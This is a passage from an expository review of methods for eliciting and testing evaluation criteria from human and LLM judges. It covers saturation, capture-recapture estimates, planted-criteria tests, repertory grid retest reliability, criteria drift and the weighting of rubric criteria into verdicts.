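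*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) counts the reference criteria that the generated list missed, rather than those it found. A criterion counts as missed if nothing on the list is similar enough to it, so the result depends on the similarity cut-off. For example, the generated criterion "gives sensible follow-up advice" might match the reference criterion "says when to see a doctor" at a low cut-off but not at a high one. On HealthBench, models that saw no examples wrote criteria quite unlike the physicians', and did better after seeing physicians' criteria for similar questions.

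A reference list contains its writers' criteria, which may not be the judge's. Suppose physicians list "recommends a follow-up appointment", but the judge thinks most follow-up appointments are a waste of time. Including that criterion in the method's list would raise recall but make the list a less accurate description of the judge. Recall is most informative when the goal is to describe a profession's standards rather than one person's.

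### Stopping when nothing new comes up

An elicitor with no reference list can keep going until new comparisons stop producing new criteria. Researchers who analyse interviews call this saturation. *Q-Sat AI* (2025) traces the idea to Glaser and Strauss in 1967 and distinguishes two kinds. Code saturation is reached when no new topics appear, and meaning saturation when further interviews add nothing of substance. A judge might mention "clear" in the second comparison but only explain in the fifteenth that it means giving doses in teaspoons, so an elicitor who stopped after ten would record the criterion without knowing what the judge meant by it.

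Repertory grid users have never agreed on how many constructs are enough. Yorke describes an early study by Hunt, which suggested that 40 comparisons among 20 acquaintances bring out nearly all the constructs a person can express. Most interviewers make between 10 and 25 comparisons. Yorke's interviewees usually ran out after 10 to 20 constructs, but their conversation suggested that they had others that the interview format did not bring out.

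Yorke also checked when the most important constructs appeared, using a separate procedure to identify them. In 27 grids, they came from the first third of the interview 8 times, the middle third 12 times and the final third 16 times, for a total of 36 because some grids had ties. An elicitor who left out the final third would have lost 16 of the 36, which suggests that stopping early is risky. The numbers are too small to be good evidence that important constructs come late, since the pattern could be an even spread.

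A short run of comparisons without new criteria is weak evidence that none remain. If each comparison had a 45% chance of revealing a new criterion, five in a row would still reveal none about 5% of the time. Using the same 5% threshold, we can't rule out a 26% chance per comparison after ten comparisons without a new criterion, or a 14% chance after 20.

If the judge may repeat criteria, the elicitor can get a better estimate by counting how often each one comes up. I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, that divides the number of criteria mentioned exactly once by the total number of mentions. If a judge makes 40 mentions of 12 criteria, and 4 of the criteria come up only once, then about 4/40, or 10%, of further mentions should be of new criteria. This estimate doesn't measure how much the new criteria matter.

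Bell and Keen proposed a statistical rule for when to stop eliciting constructs for a repertory grid. After each new construct, the interviewer recalculates the average correlation between elements and stops when it levels off. Yorke objects that such an average will level off anyway, because a thirteenth construct changes it much less than a third one does. The thirteenth could still matter most to the person.

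Repeating the interview doesn't show whether it found all of a person's criteria. Fjeld and Landfield found that people gave much the same constructs two weeks later, with correlations near 0.80, and some researchers took such results as evidence that the original sample of constructs was adequate. Yorke points out that consistent answers can still be incomplete. People can leave out the same criterion twice, as most of his science teachers did with control of the class.

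### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two lists of criteria from separate elicitors.

Suppose one elicitor finds 12 criteria, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first elicitor found 8 of the second one's 10 criteria, or 80%. If the first elicitor also found 80% of all the judge's criteria, then the total is 12 / 0.8 = 15. In general,

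estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / criteria on both

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different criteria, so the estimated coverage is 14 out of 15, or 93%.

The estimate depends on how the developer matches criteria. If "respectful tone" and "doesn't talk down to the reader" mean different things, the overlap falls from 8 to 7, the estimated total rises to about 17, and the lists together now contain 15 distinct criteria.

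More seriously, the method assumes the two searches are independent. If both elicitors use the same outputs, both will probably miss the criteria on which those outputs don't differ, and their agreement will look like a sign of thoroughness.

Suppose the judge has 20 criteria, but the outputs vary on only 15 of them. Two elicitors could still find 12 and 10 of those 15, with 8 in common. The method would again estimate 15 criteria in total and 93% coverage, because it estimates only how many criteria these outputs can reveal. The elicitors would actually have found 14 of the judge's 20 criteria, or 70%.

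Using different outputs reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because some criteria are easier to notice than others. If each elicitor has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious criteria and a 20% chance of finding each of 10 subtle ones, then on average each list will contain 11 criteria and the lists will share 8.5. The estimated total is then about 14, although the judge has 20.

The estimate can also be too high. If one elicitor uses only questions about diet and the other only questions about medicines, their lists may overlap very little because different criteria apply. It is better for both to use separate random samples of the same mixture of questions, and for one to use a different method, such as showing answers one at a time. Even then, a result like 93% is best treated as an upper limit on coverage.

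### Planting known criteria

In the remaining test, the developer creates the judge and so knows the total number of criteria. The developer chooses the criteria, generates the judge's choices from them, runs the contrast method on those choices, and counts how many criteria the method recovers.

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) did something close to this with two improved versions of *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The first asks the model for more general principles and keeps the most typical one in each cluster, whereas the original picks one at random. The second also groups pairs that differ in similar ways and shows the model three of these pairs at a time.

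The researchers took 150 responses from a harmlessness dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite each according to one of five planted principles. They labeled the original response as rejected and the rewrite as chosen. They extracted principles from 100 of these pairs and tested them on the other 50. A model also rated how similar each extracted list was to the planted list, from 1 to 10.

| List | Choices predicted correctly | Similarity to the planted principles |
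|---|---|---|
| Original method | 92.0% | 5.0 |
| First improved version | 94.0% | 5.0 |
| Second improved version | 93.0% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated principles, such as preferring cats to dogs | 62.5% | 2.2 |
| The planted principles themselves | Not tested | 5.8 |

All three methods predicted the choices well, but this doesn't show that any of them found all five principles. A list of only four principles could correctly predict the 80% of pairs that depend on those four. If it also got 62.5% of the other pairs right, as the unrelated list did overall, it would score 92.5% in total, which is about what the three methods scored.

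The similarity scores are hard to interpret because the planted list scored only 5.8 when the model compared it with itself. As a rough guide, if a recovered principle scores 5.8 and a missing one scores 2.2, an average of 5.0 means that about four of the five principles were recovered. But five vague versions of the right principles could produce the same average. Having people count the recovered principles would be more informative.

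The test was also easy in some respects. Each principle determined a fifth of the choices, so none was rare. GPT-4o had rewritten every chosen response, which may have left other differences that a method could detect. On 500 ordinary pairs from the same dataset, the three methods predicted 60.6% to 60.8% of the choices, compared with 56.6% for the unrelated principles.

A better test would plant criteria that contrast methods are likely to miss. For the health judge, the developer could write a program that chooses between answers using fixed rules.

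| What to plant | The failure it tests for |
|---|---|
| A preference for short answers, on which most pairs differ | Missing even a common criterion |
| A ban on private details, which 1% of answers reveal | Losing rare criteria in sampling or filtering |
| A preference for plain wording, in answers where short and plain usually go together | Recording one criterion under another's name |
| A ban on invented sources, when every answer contains one | Overlooking flaws that both answers share |
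| No preference about bullet points, although the answers differ in them | Adding criteria the judge does not have |

The developer should report the result for each criterion as well as the total, since a method that finds four common criteria but misses the ban on private details may be unsuitable for medical use. Testing the method on ten artificial judges with different criteria, rather than just one, would show whether it usually finds rare criteria or was lucky once.

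Researchers can count exactly how many planted criteria a method finds, but that count measures the method and doesn't show how complete any particular list is. An artificial judge applies clearly worded rules the same way every time, whereas a person may have criteria that are hard to put into words, or may get tired and overlook a fault. A method that finds 90% of planted criteria will therefore probably find a smaller share of a real judge's. If a method misses the planted ban on private details, it is unlikely to do better with a person.

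## Whether the criteria stay the same

A list of criteria that describes a judge well today may be wrong next month. An elicitor can check by interviewing the judge again, but first has to decide what should stay the same.

| What might stay the same | How to measure it | What could change anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The list of criteria | Share of the criteria that the judge names again | The judge still names "clear", but now accepts medical terms as clear |
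| The ratings | How closely new ratings of the same outputs match the old ones | The judge rates privacy as before, but no longer mentions it unprompted |
| The structure | Whether the same criteria still go together, and how closely | The judge becomes stricter and lowers every rating, but short answers still rate as the clearest |

### Retesting repertory grids

Yorke describes two early studies of whether people name the same constructs again. In 1951, Hunt gave students two lists of roles that had different titles but similar attributes, and about 70% of the students' constructs were common to both. In 1961, Fjeld and Landfield reported correlations near 0.80, whether or not the students had picked different acquaintances for the retest. People therefore seem to have a fairly settled stock of constructs for describing acquaintances. Their constructs for model outputs may be less stable,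 because swapping a set of harmless answers for a set that includes a leaked diagnosis probably changes more than swapping one boss for another.

Fjeld and Landfield also tested whether ratings stayed the same. Students sorted 15 acquaintances on 15 constructs and could answer "not able to decide" or "not applicable". When they repeated the task two weeks later, 83% of the entries were the same, so on average about 38 of the 225 entries in each grid changed.

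Yorke had his science teachers repeat their ratings by post after about four days. His index compares the total change with the largest change possible, so 1 means no change. The median was 0.75 for 14 teachers at the start of the school year and 0.81 for 11 of them at the end. These figures are less impressive than they look, because someone rating at random on a five-point scale would still score about 0.5.

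The structure of a grid seems to last longer. In a 1992 study, 82 Spanish and American participants completed grids four times. Most structural measures were stable, with a typical correlation of 0.85 over periods of up to a month. For *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, Smith (2000) interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year. The overall strength of the correlations among each teacher's constructs had a retest reliability of 0.87, and the pattern of relationships between constructs had a reliability of 0.77. But two people's constructs can be entirely different and still correlate equally strongly, so a stable score of this kind is no evidence that a judge's criteria have stayed the same.

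Bannister and Mair tested what happens when the elements change. People ranked objects or photographs on supplied constructs and did so again six weeks later, with either the same elements or new ones. Yorke reports the figures for how far the relationships between constructs stayed the same.

| Elements | Same elements again | New elements |
|---|---|---|
| 15 common objects | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 10 photographs of people | 0.86 | 0.72 |
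| 15 photographs of people | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Replacing the elements with new ones made little difference when they were objects and a moderate difference when they were ten photographs. Using 15 photographs instead of ten made a bigger difference than replacing them. Yorke suggests that people rank extreme cases consistently but rank middling ones almost at random. A judge who ranks many health answers of similar quality may likewise look inconsistent without having changed their criteria.

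People's ratings can also change while the structure of their constructs stays stable. Fransella and Joyston-Bechal followed a psychotherapy group for a year. The members rated themselves and one another five times on 20 supplied constructs. The relationships between the constructs did not change significantly, but the members' views of one another changed markedly.

Group averages can hide instability in individuals too. Sperlinger retested people after about eight months, and many later writers cited his reliability figure of 0.95. Yorke points out that this figure came from averages across the whole group. For the 18 individuals who completed both grids, the correlation averaged 0.57, and for four of them it was between −0.06 and 0.18.

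A mistake by the respondent can have a similar effect on a single grid. One of Yorke's respondents seems to have reversed the scale for one construct at the retest. This lowered an index of construct relationships from 0.96 to 0.50, but lowered Yorke's own index only from 0.89 to 0.84. An elicitor who gets a surprisingly low figure should check for a reversed scale before concluding that the judge has changed.

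### When change is an improvement

Kelly saw people as "a form of motion" who revise their constructs when events prove them wrong, so he would not have expected perfect agreement. Bannister and Mair therefore argued that a good grid should show both predictable stability and predictable change. If therapy has changed how a client sees other people, a grid that comes out the same before and after has failed to detect the change.

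If a judge gives the same list of criteria in two interviews and adds "no invented sources" in a third, it would be a mistake to prefer the old list just because the judge gave it twice.

The interview can cause some of the change. Yorke cites Reid's view that grids are as likely to bring about new ways of seeing things as to measure existing ones. In the 1992 study, people's constructs became more tightly related with each grid they completed. If "short" and "clear" match more closely at the second interview, the first interview may have caused this.

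### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues described two forms of criteria drift among their nine participants, who were grading the names an LLM extracted from tweets. Participants added criteria when they met new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were.

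One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Consistent grades over time can therefore make someone's criteria look more stable than they are.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the matter, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* found that some themes people had listed beforehand became less common once they reviewed outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. This is more worrying with experts, who may drop a criterion that rests on professional knowledge because it wasn't relevant to any output in the sample.

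More recent studies have measured how often verdicts change when the outputs stay the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones. If the reversals were random, even a perfect list of criteria could predict only about 80% of these choices, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The 80% figure is a rough estimate because the sample was small and people could answer "about the same".

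Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one written by a person. The human-written idea was the same both times, although the scientists did not know it would be repeated. Their overall ratings of it had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One scientist's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than ordinary inconsistency.

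The scientists also rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. The weight of each quality in the overall rating did not change significantly, and the researchers concluded that scientists' priorities are stable while their standards drift. The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for inconsistency, because the repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points with a 95% confidence interval of −0.12 to 1.01. The stable weights are group averages, so opposite changes in individual scientists' weights would have cancelled out. Because the researchers supplied the eight qualities, the study can't show whether the scientists would have named the same ones twice.

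Some inconsistent ratings may not reflect any criterion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone's ratings of the same response to the same prompt were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference but had to give a number. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. For example, someone rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Balance and evasiveness could both belong on that person's list of criteria, with weights that depend on which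 one comes to mind.

These 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The categories also depend on the researchers' reading of each case. PRISM annotators rated several responses side by side, so the greeting may have scored 100 beside poor replies and 10 beside good ones.

Discarding inconsistent judges can change the result. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether models trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

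### Criteria found and criteria created by the question

When a judge names a new criterion, the elicitor may have uncovered something the judge already cared about or may have given them the idea. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) had twelve participants use a system that generates small apps, such as a trip planner, and adds marks that invite changes. A mark might offer a calendar in place of a list. After each session, participants said whether each mark had brought up a preference already on their mind or one that emerged from seeing the mark. Of 169 preferences, 63% had emerged from seeing the mark.

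When participants expressed a preference at a mark, they picked one of the offered alternatives 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues found no sign that people reused their choices in later sessions, but this is weak evidence that the preferences did not last, because each session produced a different app and only six pairs of choices in the study were comparable.

A preference that appears when someone sees an option may have existed before. Someone who has never thought of a calendar may have been irritated by lists for years. The participants' answers can't show whether the calendar revealed an old preference or created a new one, but a judge's earlier choices can help.

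Suppose the elicitor asks a judge halfway through a session whether citations matter, and the judge says yes. The elicitor then looks back at 30 earlier pairs in which only one answer had citations. If the judge chose the answer with citations in 25 of them, they were probably already using that criterion, or one closely related to it, and the question helped them put it into words. If they chose it in only 15 of the earlier pairs but in 25 of 30 similar pairs after the question, the question probably led them to start using it.

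A criterion that a judge formed only because of the question may still be worth keeping. A judge who had never thought about privacy, for example, may be glad that somebody asked. But such a criterion is a poor basis for predicting how users will react, since nobody will ask them the question first.

### Whether a second run finds the same features

Extraction programs also give different results when rerun. *Inverse Constitutional AI* picks one principle at random from each cluster, so a second run on the same data can produce a list with different wording. The method of Movva and colleagues relies on a sparse autoencoder, whose training starts from random values set by the seed.

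In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that the autoencoders learned different features. Smaller autoencoders tended to share more features across seeds. This is mildly encouraging for Movva and colleagues' method, which uses 32 features where others use thousands, but a developer would still need to test on preference data whether the same features appear with different seeds.

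Two sets of features can differ and yet describe the same data equally well. Suppose one run learns a direction L for length and a direction F for formality, and that response A exceeds response B by 3 units of length and 1 of formality. Another run might learn the directions L + F and L − F instead. The difference between the responses is the same in both:

3L + F = 2(L + F) + (L − F)

The first run would give the developer "long" and "formal", and the second would give "long and formal" and "long but casual". In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features of trained autoencoders that changed with the seed tended to lie within subspaces that stayed the same, as L and F do here. A name that changes between runs may therefore still describe part of a stable pattern.

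In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each autoencoder with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for reconstructing the data. They matched each set of directions to the reference separately. The table shows how often both matchings paired a feature with the same reference feature, and how often the directions were also closely aligned (cosine similarity above 0.7).

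| Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and closely aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

By 25 million tokens, the autoencoder reconstructed the data almost as well as the reference, although few of its features were closely aligned with the reference's. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that another run would find the same criteria. Even the 0.7 cut-off is fairly generous. If the vectors for "long" (L) and "formal" (F) are perpendicular and have equal magnitude, the cosine similarity between L and L + F is 0.71, so "long" and "long and formal" would count as the same feature.

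Matching procedures of this kind give every feature a partner, even when the match is poor. In one moderately aligned pair, a language model described one feature as words about medical topics and the other as mathematical expressions and code. Researchers therefore need to compare what matched features mean. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also compares their effects, by removing each feature and checking whether the output changes in the same way. For preference data, a developer could check whether two matched features predict the same choices.

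A practical precaution is to run the extraction ten times with different seeds and report how many runs produced each criterion. A criterion that appears in nine runs is unlikely to be an accident of the seed, but one that appears in only two may be spurious or may be a real criterion that applies to very few pairs.

### A retest design

The following order works for a human judge. It changes one thing at a time.

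1. Elicit the list in the usual way and save the outputs, choices and ratings. Repeat a few comparisons near the end, to see how often verdicts change when the judge has had little time to learn anything.
2. After two to four weeks, repeat the interview with the same outputs, keeping the earlier list and choices hidden. With a shorter gap the judge may remember their answers, and a longer one leaves more time for real change.
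3. Once the judge has produced a new list, bring out the old one and have them rate the same outputs on it again. Showing it earlier would remind them what to say.
4. On another day, repeat the interview with new outputs from the same source.
5. Match the criteria by meaning. "Short" and "doesn't waste my time" may look equivalent, but a judge who rates a long, useful answer differently on the two is using two criteria.
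6. Report the list, the ratings and the structure separately.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Same outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria that the judge named again | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Ratings within one point of the original | 88% | Cannot be compared |
| Correlation between the old and new structures | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The drop from nine criteria to six suggests that some criteria depend on the outputs, although a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Random ratings on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the 88% should be compared with that baseline.

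The nine repeated criteria also need a baseline. If a different judge, shown the same outputs, names seven of the original 12, most of the agreement comes from criteria that nearly everyone mentions. In a similar comparison by Kim and colleagues, participants' opinions of the different types of mark correlated weakly with their own opinions in other sessions (0.20) and not at all with other people's (−0.01).

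With an LLM judge, the developer should also keep the model version and the instructions fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a new version as a new measuring instrument, and found that the direction and size of its effect differed between proposals and code reviews. Small changes to the instructions can also lower many scores without adding any criterion. For example, *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system it scores, simulates a stricter judge partly by telling it to choose the lower score when two scores seem equally suitable. If the developer keeps a set of old outputs and has the judge score them again, any consistent change in their scores must come from the judge.

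### Telling noise from learning

Two sessions are not enough to tell whether a judge who reverses a verdict has learned something or is just inconsistent, but a third can help. If the reversals are random, the order of the sessions makes no difference, so the third verdict should agree with the first about as often as with the second. If the judge has learned something, the third verdict should usually agree with the second. Suppose 20 verdicts changed between the first two sessions, and the third session agrees with the second on 16 of them. Random reversals would produce at least 16 agreements less than 1% of the time. But the judge may just remember the second session, so the gap before the third should be reasonably long.

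Learning a new criterion should also change the ratings of some outputs more than others. A judge who has added "no invented sources" should lower their ratings of old answers that invent sources and leave most other ratings unchanged. If the ratings of 8 out of 10 such answers fall by at least a point, compared with 2 out of 20 for other answers, the new criterion probably explains the change. If all the ratings fall by about the same amount, the judge has more likely become stricter overall.

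Repeating unchanged outputs also helps researchers avoid mistaking a more generous judge for a better system. Between their two rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen used the scientists' first ratings to improve how their system selected ideas. The AI-generated ideas then scored 0.29 points higher, but the repeated idea gained 0.44, so the higher scores were not evidence that the system had improved.

When the evidence suggests that the judge has learned, the elicitor can show them both verdicts and ask which one they stand by. If the judge prefers the new verdict and can explain why, the elicitor should update the list of criteria and ask the judge to regrade the earlier outputs, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through grading. If the judge can't decide, it is better to record a tie than to look for a criterion that explains the comparison.

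## From a list of criteria to a verdict

A complete list of criteria may not determine which answer wins. Suppose a judge's only criteria are that an answer should be short and should say when to see a doctor. A user asks about a mild cough. Answer A is short but leaves out the advice, while answer B is long and includes it. If shortness has 40% of the weight and the advice has 60%, B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the weights are swapped, A wins. Both weightings are reasonable, and nothing on the list favours one over the other.

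The weights may also depend on the question. Someone who has been coughing for a month needs the advice more than someone who started yesterday, and someone who asks how many bones are in the hand doesn't need it at all. A veto, such as the ban on revealing a diagnosis, has no weight in the usual sense. Whoever applies the list has to decide how to handle these cases unless the judge has explained them.

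### One list, several ways to apply it

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues divide methods like *Inverse Constitutional AI* into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles that might explain the recorded choices. An annotator applies each principle to each pair and records its vote. An executor then reaches the verdict. It is usually a language model that reads the whole list of principles and picks a winner, so nobody can see how it resolves conflicts between them.

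The researchers tested how much the executor matters by keeping the principles fixed and changing only how they were combined. They ran the test on all 18 combinations of three preference datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six language models, with 30 principles in each list. The table shows the average share of held-out choices that each executor predicted.

| Executor | How it reaches a verdict | Original principles | Refined principles |
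|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the list and picks a response | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | Counts the votes of every principle that applies | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | Follows the most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | Follows a flowchart fitted to earlier choices | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Boosted trees | Adds up the results of many flowcharts | 61.3% | 64.6% |

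With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote picked the same response only 73.4% of the time. When they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the recorded choice, so their accuracies imply that the model alone was right in about 15% of comparisons and the majority vote alone in about 11%. The model therefore had some advantage, but it also made many mistakes that the vote avoided.

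A flowchart is easy to read but needs many end points to reproduce a majority vote. With 29 principles that all apply, it needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Each path to an end point that picks response A must include at least 15 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could reverse the majority. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so each path covers at most 2¹⁴ of the 2²⁸ combinations in which A wins. A small flowchart therefore has to rely on only a few of the principles.

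A more complete list of principles can produce worse verdicts if each principle gets one vote. On Chatbot Arena, the accuracy of majority voting fell once the list grew beyond 20 to 30 principles, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

### What better wording can fix

Clifford and colleagues also tried improving the principles. Their refinement step, ICAI+, tests each candidate principle on up to 100 comparisons and discards the ones that rarely apply or are often wrong. A language model then rewrites the middling ones to correct their errors.

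Refinement raised the agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78.4%, and nearly closed the gap in their accuracy. One likely reason is that many refined principles contain their own exceptions. For example, under one principle, responses should include concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Writing the exception into the list lets a person read it and object to it, instead of leaving that decision about context to the executor.

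But refinement hardly changed how often two models agreed on which response a principle favored. When both models treated the principle as applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time before refinement and 73.0% after. A single model matched its own earlier votes 80.5% of the time, so inconsistency within each model could account for much of the disagreement between models, but not all of it.

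Two different lists can also predict choices equally well. On PRISM, a list from DeepSeek v3.1 emphasised understanding the user's concern and relationships, while one from GPT-4o-mini included advice on cash flow and regular maintenance. When each model applied its own list, DeepSeek v3.1 predicted 65.7% of the choices and GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0%. The researchers picked this pair because the scores matched, so the example shows only that such a match can happen. With a majority vote as the executor, the scores were 65.2% and 60.8%, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini had relied partly on preferences missing from its list.

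### Verdicts that every weighting supports

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose a strict rule for deciding when a list justifies a verdict. Let xₖ be +1 if answer A is better on criterion k, −1 if B is better, and 0 if they are equal. With weights wₖ that add up to 1, A's advantage is

Σ wₖxₖ

The judge states which weightings are admissible. A wins only if this sum is positive for all of them, and B wins only if it is negative for all of them. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

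For the two answers about a cough, A's advantage is the weight of shortness minus the weight of the advice. If shortness can have a weight anywhere from 40% to 60%, the advantage ranges from −0.2 to +0.2, so neither answer is a supported winner. If the judge gives shortness at most 40%, the advantage is at most −0.2, so B wins. If the judge requires only that every weight be positive, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

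Pan and colleagues applied limits of this kind to 30,425 comparisons in HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged conversations on four qualities, including task performance and safety. They allowed each quality between 20% and 40% of the weight, so an answer that is better on three qualities and worse on one always wins, because the three carry at least 60% of the weight. The limits settled 756 conflicts. Where the person had picked a clear winner, these verdicts differed from the person's choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when one answer was better without any conflict. In 238 of the 756, the losing answer was better only on safety, so allowing safety up to 55% of the weight left them undecided again.

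People can disagree about which answer is better overall even when they agree on which is better on every criterion. In MultiPref, another preference dataset, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs for which all four people agreed which answer was better on each criterion, but neither answer was better on all three. In seven of these pairs, the raters chose different overall winners.

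### LLM judges that supply their own trade-off

An LLM judge may pick a winner even when its instructions forbid it. Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact results of comparing two responses on five pass-or-fail criteria, such as correctness and concision. Step-by-step reasoning was off or unavailable. When the criteria conflicted, the models had to report the comparison as undecided, without using weights, priorities or a majority vote. They still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. All six handled every case without a conflict correctly, so general confusion doesn't explain the errors.

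The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response both times, and it was always the one that was better on more criteria. At least in these cases, the models behaved as if they counted each criterion equally.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. In one, the model wrote that the criteria conflicted four to one, then sided with the majority anyway.

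However, reasoning can't reveal a preference that nobody has stated. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol followed the explicit rule in all 400 conflicts that it judged from the responses themselves. When the instructions left the trade-off open and allowed it to answer "undecided", it picked a winner in 176 of the 400. In 119 of those 176, it gave no reason for ranking one criterion above another. It picked a winner in 5% of one-against-one conflicts but in 96% of four-against-one conflicts. Siding with the majority of criteria may often be sensible, but it could be dangerous if the one criterion is medical accuracy and the other four are matters of style.

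The verdict also depends on whose criterion scores the rule uses. Pan and colleagues applied the no-conflict rule to 2,707 MultiPref comparisons. The result contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when the rule used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of the other three raters' scores. Part of this gap may come from raters favouring their overall choice when they score the separate qualities, as the students who disliked the cold teacher seem to have done. Even so, a developer can't assume that one person's scores can replace another's.

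### Asking which criteria matter more

Developers often give every criterion the same weight, which lets minor criteria outweigh correctness and counts overlapping ones twice. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a separate set of weights for each prompt.

Their method also uses comparison, but between criteria instead of outputs. For every pair of criteria, a language model picks the more important one, once in each order. If it picks the same criterion both times, the program sets the ratio of that criterion's importance to the other's at a fixed value α, and otherwise at 1. The program puts these ratios in a matrix and takes its principal eigenvector as the set of weights that best reconciles them. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model repeats them.

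Ranking the criteria may not be enough to settle a verdict, because the ratio between their weights also matters. Suppose a judge ranks correctness first, advice about doctors second and shortness third. With α = 2, the weights are 49%, 31% and 20%, so a wrong answer that meets the other two criteria narrowly beats a correct one that meets neither. With α = 3, the weights are 58%, 28% and 14%, and the correct answer wins.

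On six benchmarks, the method predicted people's preferences more accurately than equal weights did, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On RubricBench, for example, accuracy was 79.5% instead of 77.1%. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results slightly. The weights also come from a language model, which they acknowledge may not know enough about fields such as healthcare. It would be easy to ask the judge the same questions instead.

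A criterion's written weight may not match its actual effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that when LLM judges give graded scores, equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal amounts. If a judge scores short answers 0.9 and long ones 0.1, but gives 0.6 for advice about doctors and 0.4 for its absence, shortness has four times the effect. Developers should check the spread of each criterion's scores before trusting the weights.

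### Recovering weights from a few choices

A judge's choices can narrow the range of possible weights without the judge naming any numbers. Each choice rules out every weighting under which the other answer would have won.

With three criteria, the possible weightings form a triangle. If the judge prefers the long answer with advice about doctors to the short one without it, the advice must outweigh shortness, which removes half the triangle. The elicitor then shows a correct answer that meets neither of the other criteria beside a wrong one that meets both. If the judge chooses the correct answer, correctness must have more than half the total weight, which leaves only an eighth of the triangle. The exact weights are still unknown, but these two choices settle every conflict among three pass-or-fail criteria. The judge will prefer the correct answer if only one is correct, and otherwise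 the one with advice about doctors.

Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters. They used 180 earlier comparisons in which helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted, with up to four from each rater. At least one weighting of the three criteria fitted the choices of 78 raters, although 14 of them had made no clear choice to fit. The narrowed weights settled 110 more of the 4,847 later comparisons than the no-conflict rule did. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of those 110, and 16 of the 106 verdicts (15%) were wrong, compared with 0.7% of verdicts without a conflict.

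Using more comparisons, up to eight per rater, did not help. No weighting fitted four of the raters, and the number of extra verdicts fell to 98. Those raters may have been inconsistent or had a rule that fixed weights can't express, such as caring about harmlessness only when a request is risky.

Choices between outputs can reveal the relative weights of criteria only when those criteria conflict in some of the pairs. If no pair sets privacy against another criterion, the choices are compatible with almost any weight for privacy. The list may then include privacy and still not settle whether a correct answer that leaks a diagnosis is better than a wrong one that doesn't.

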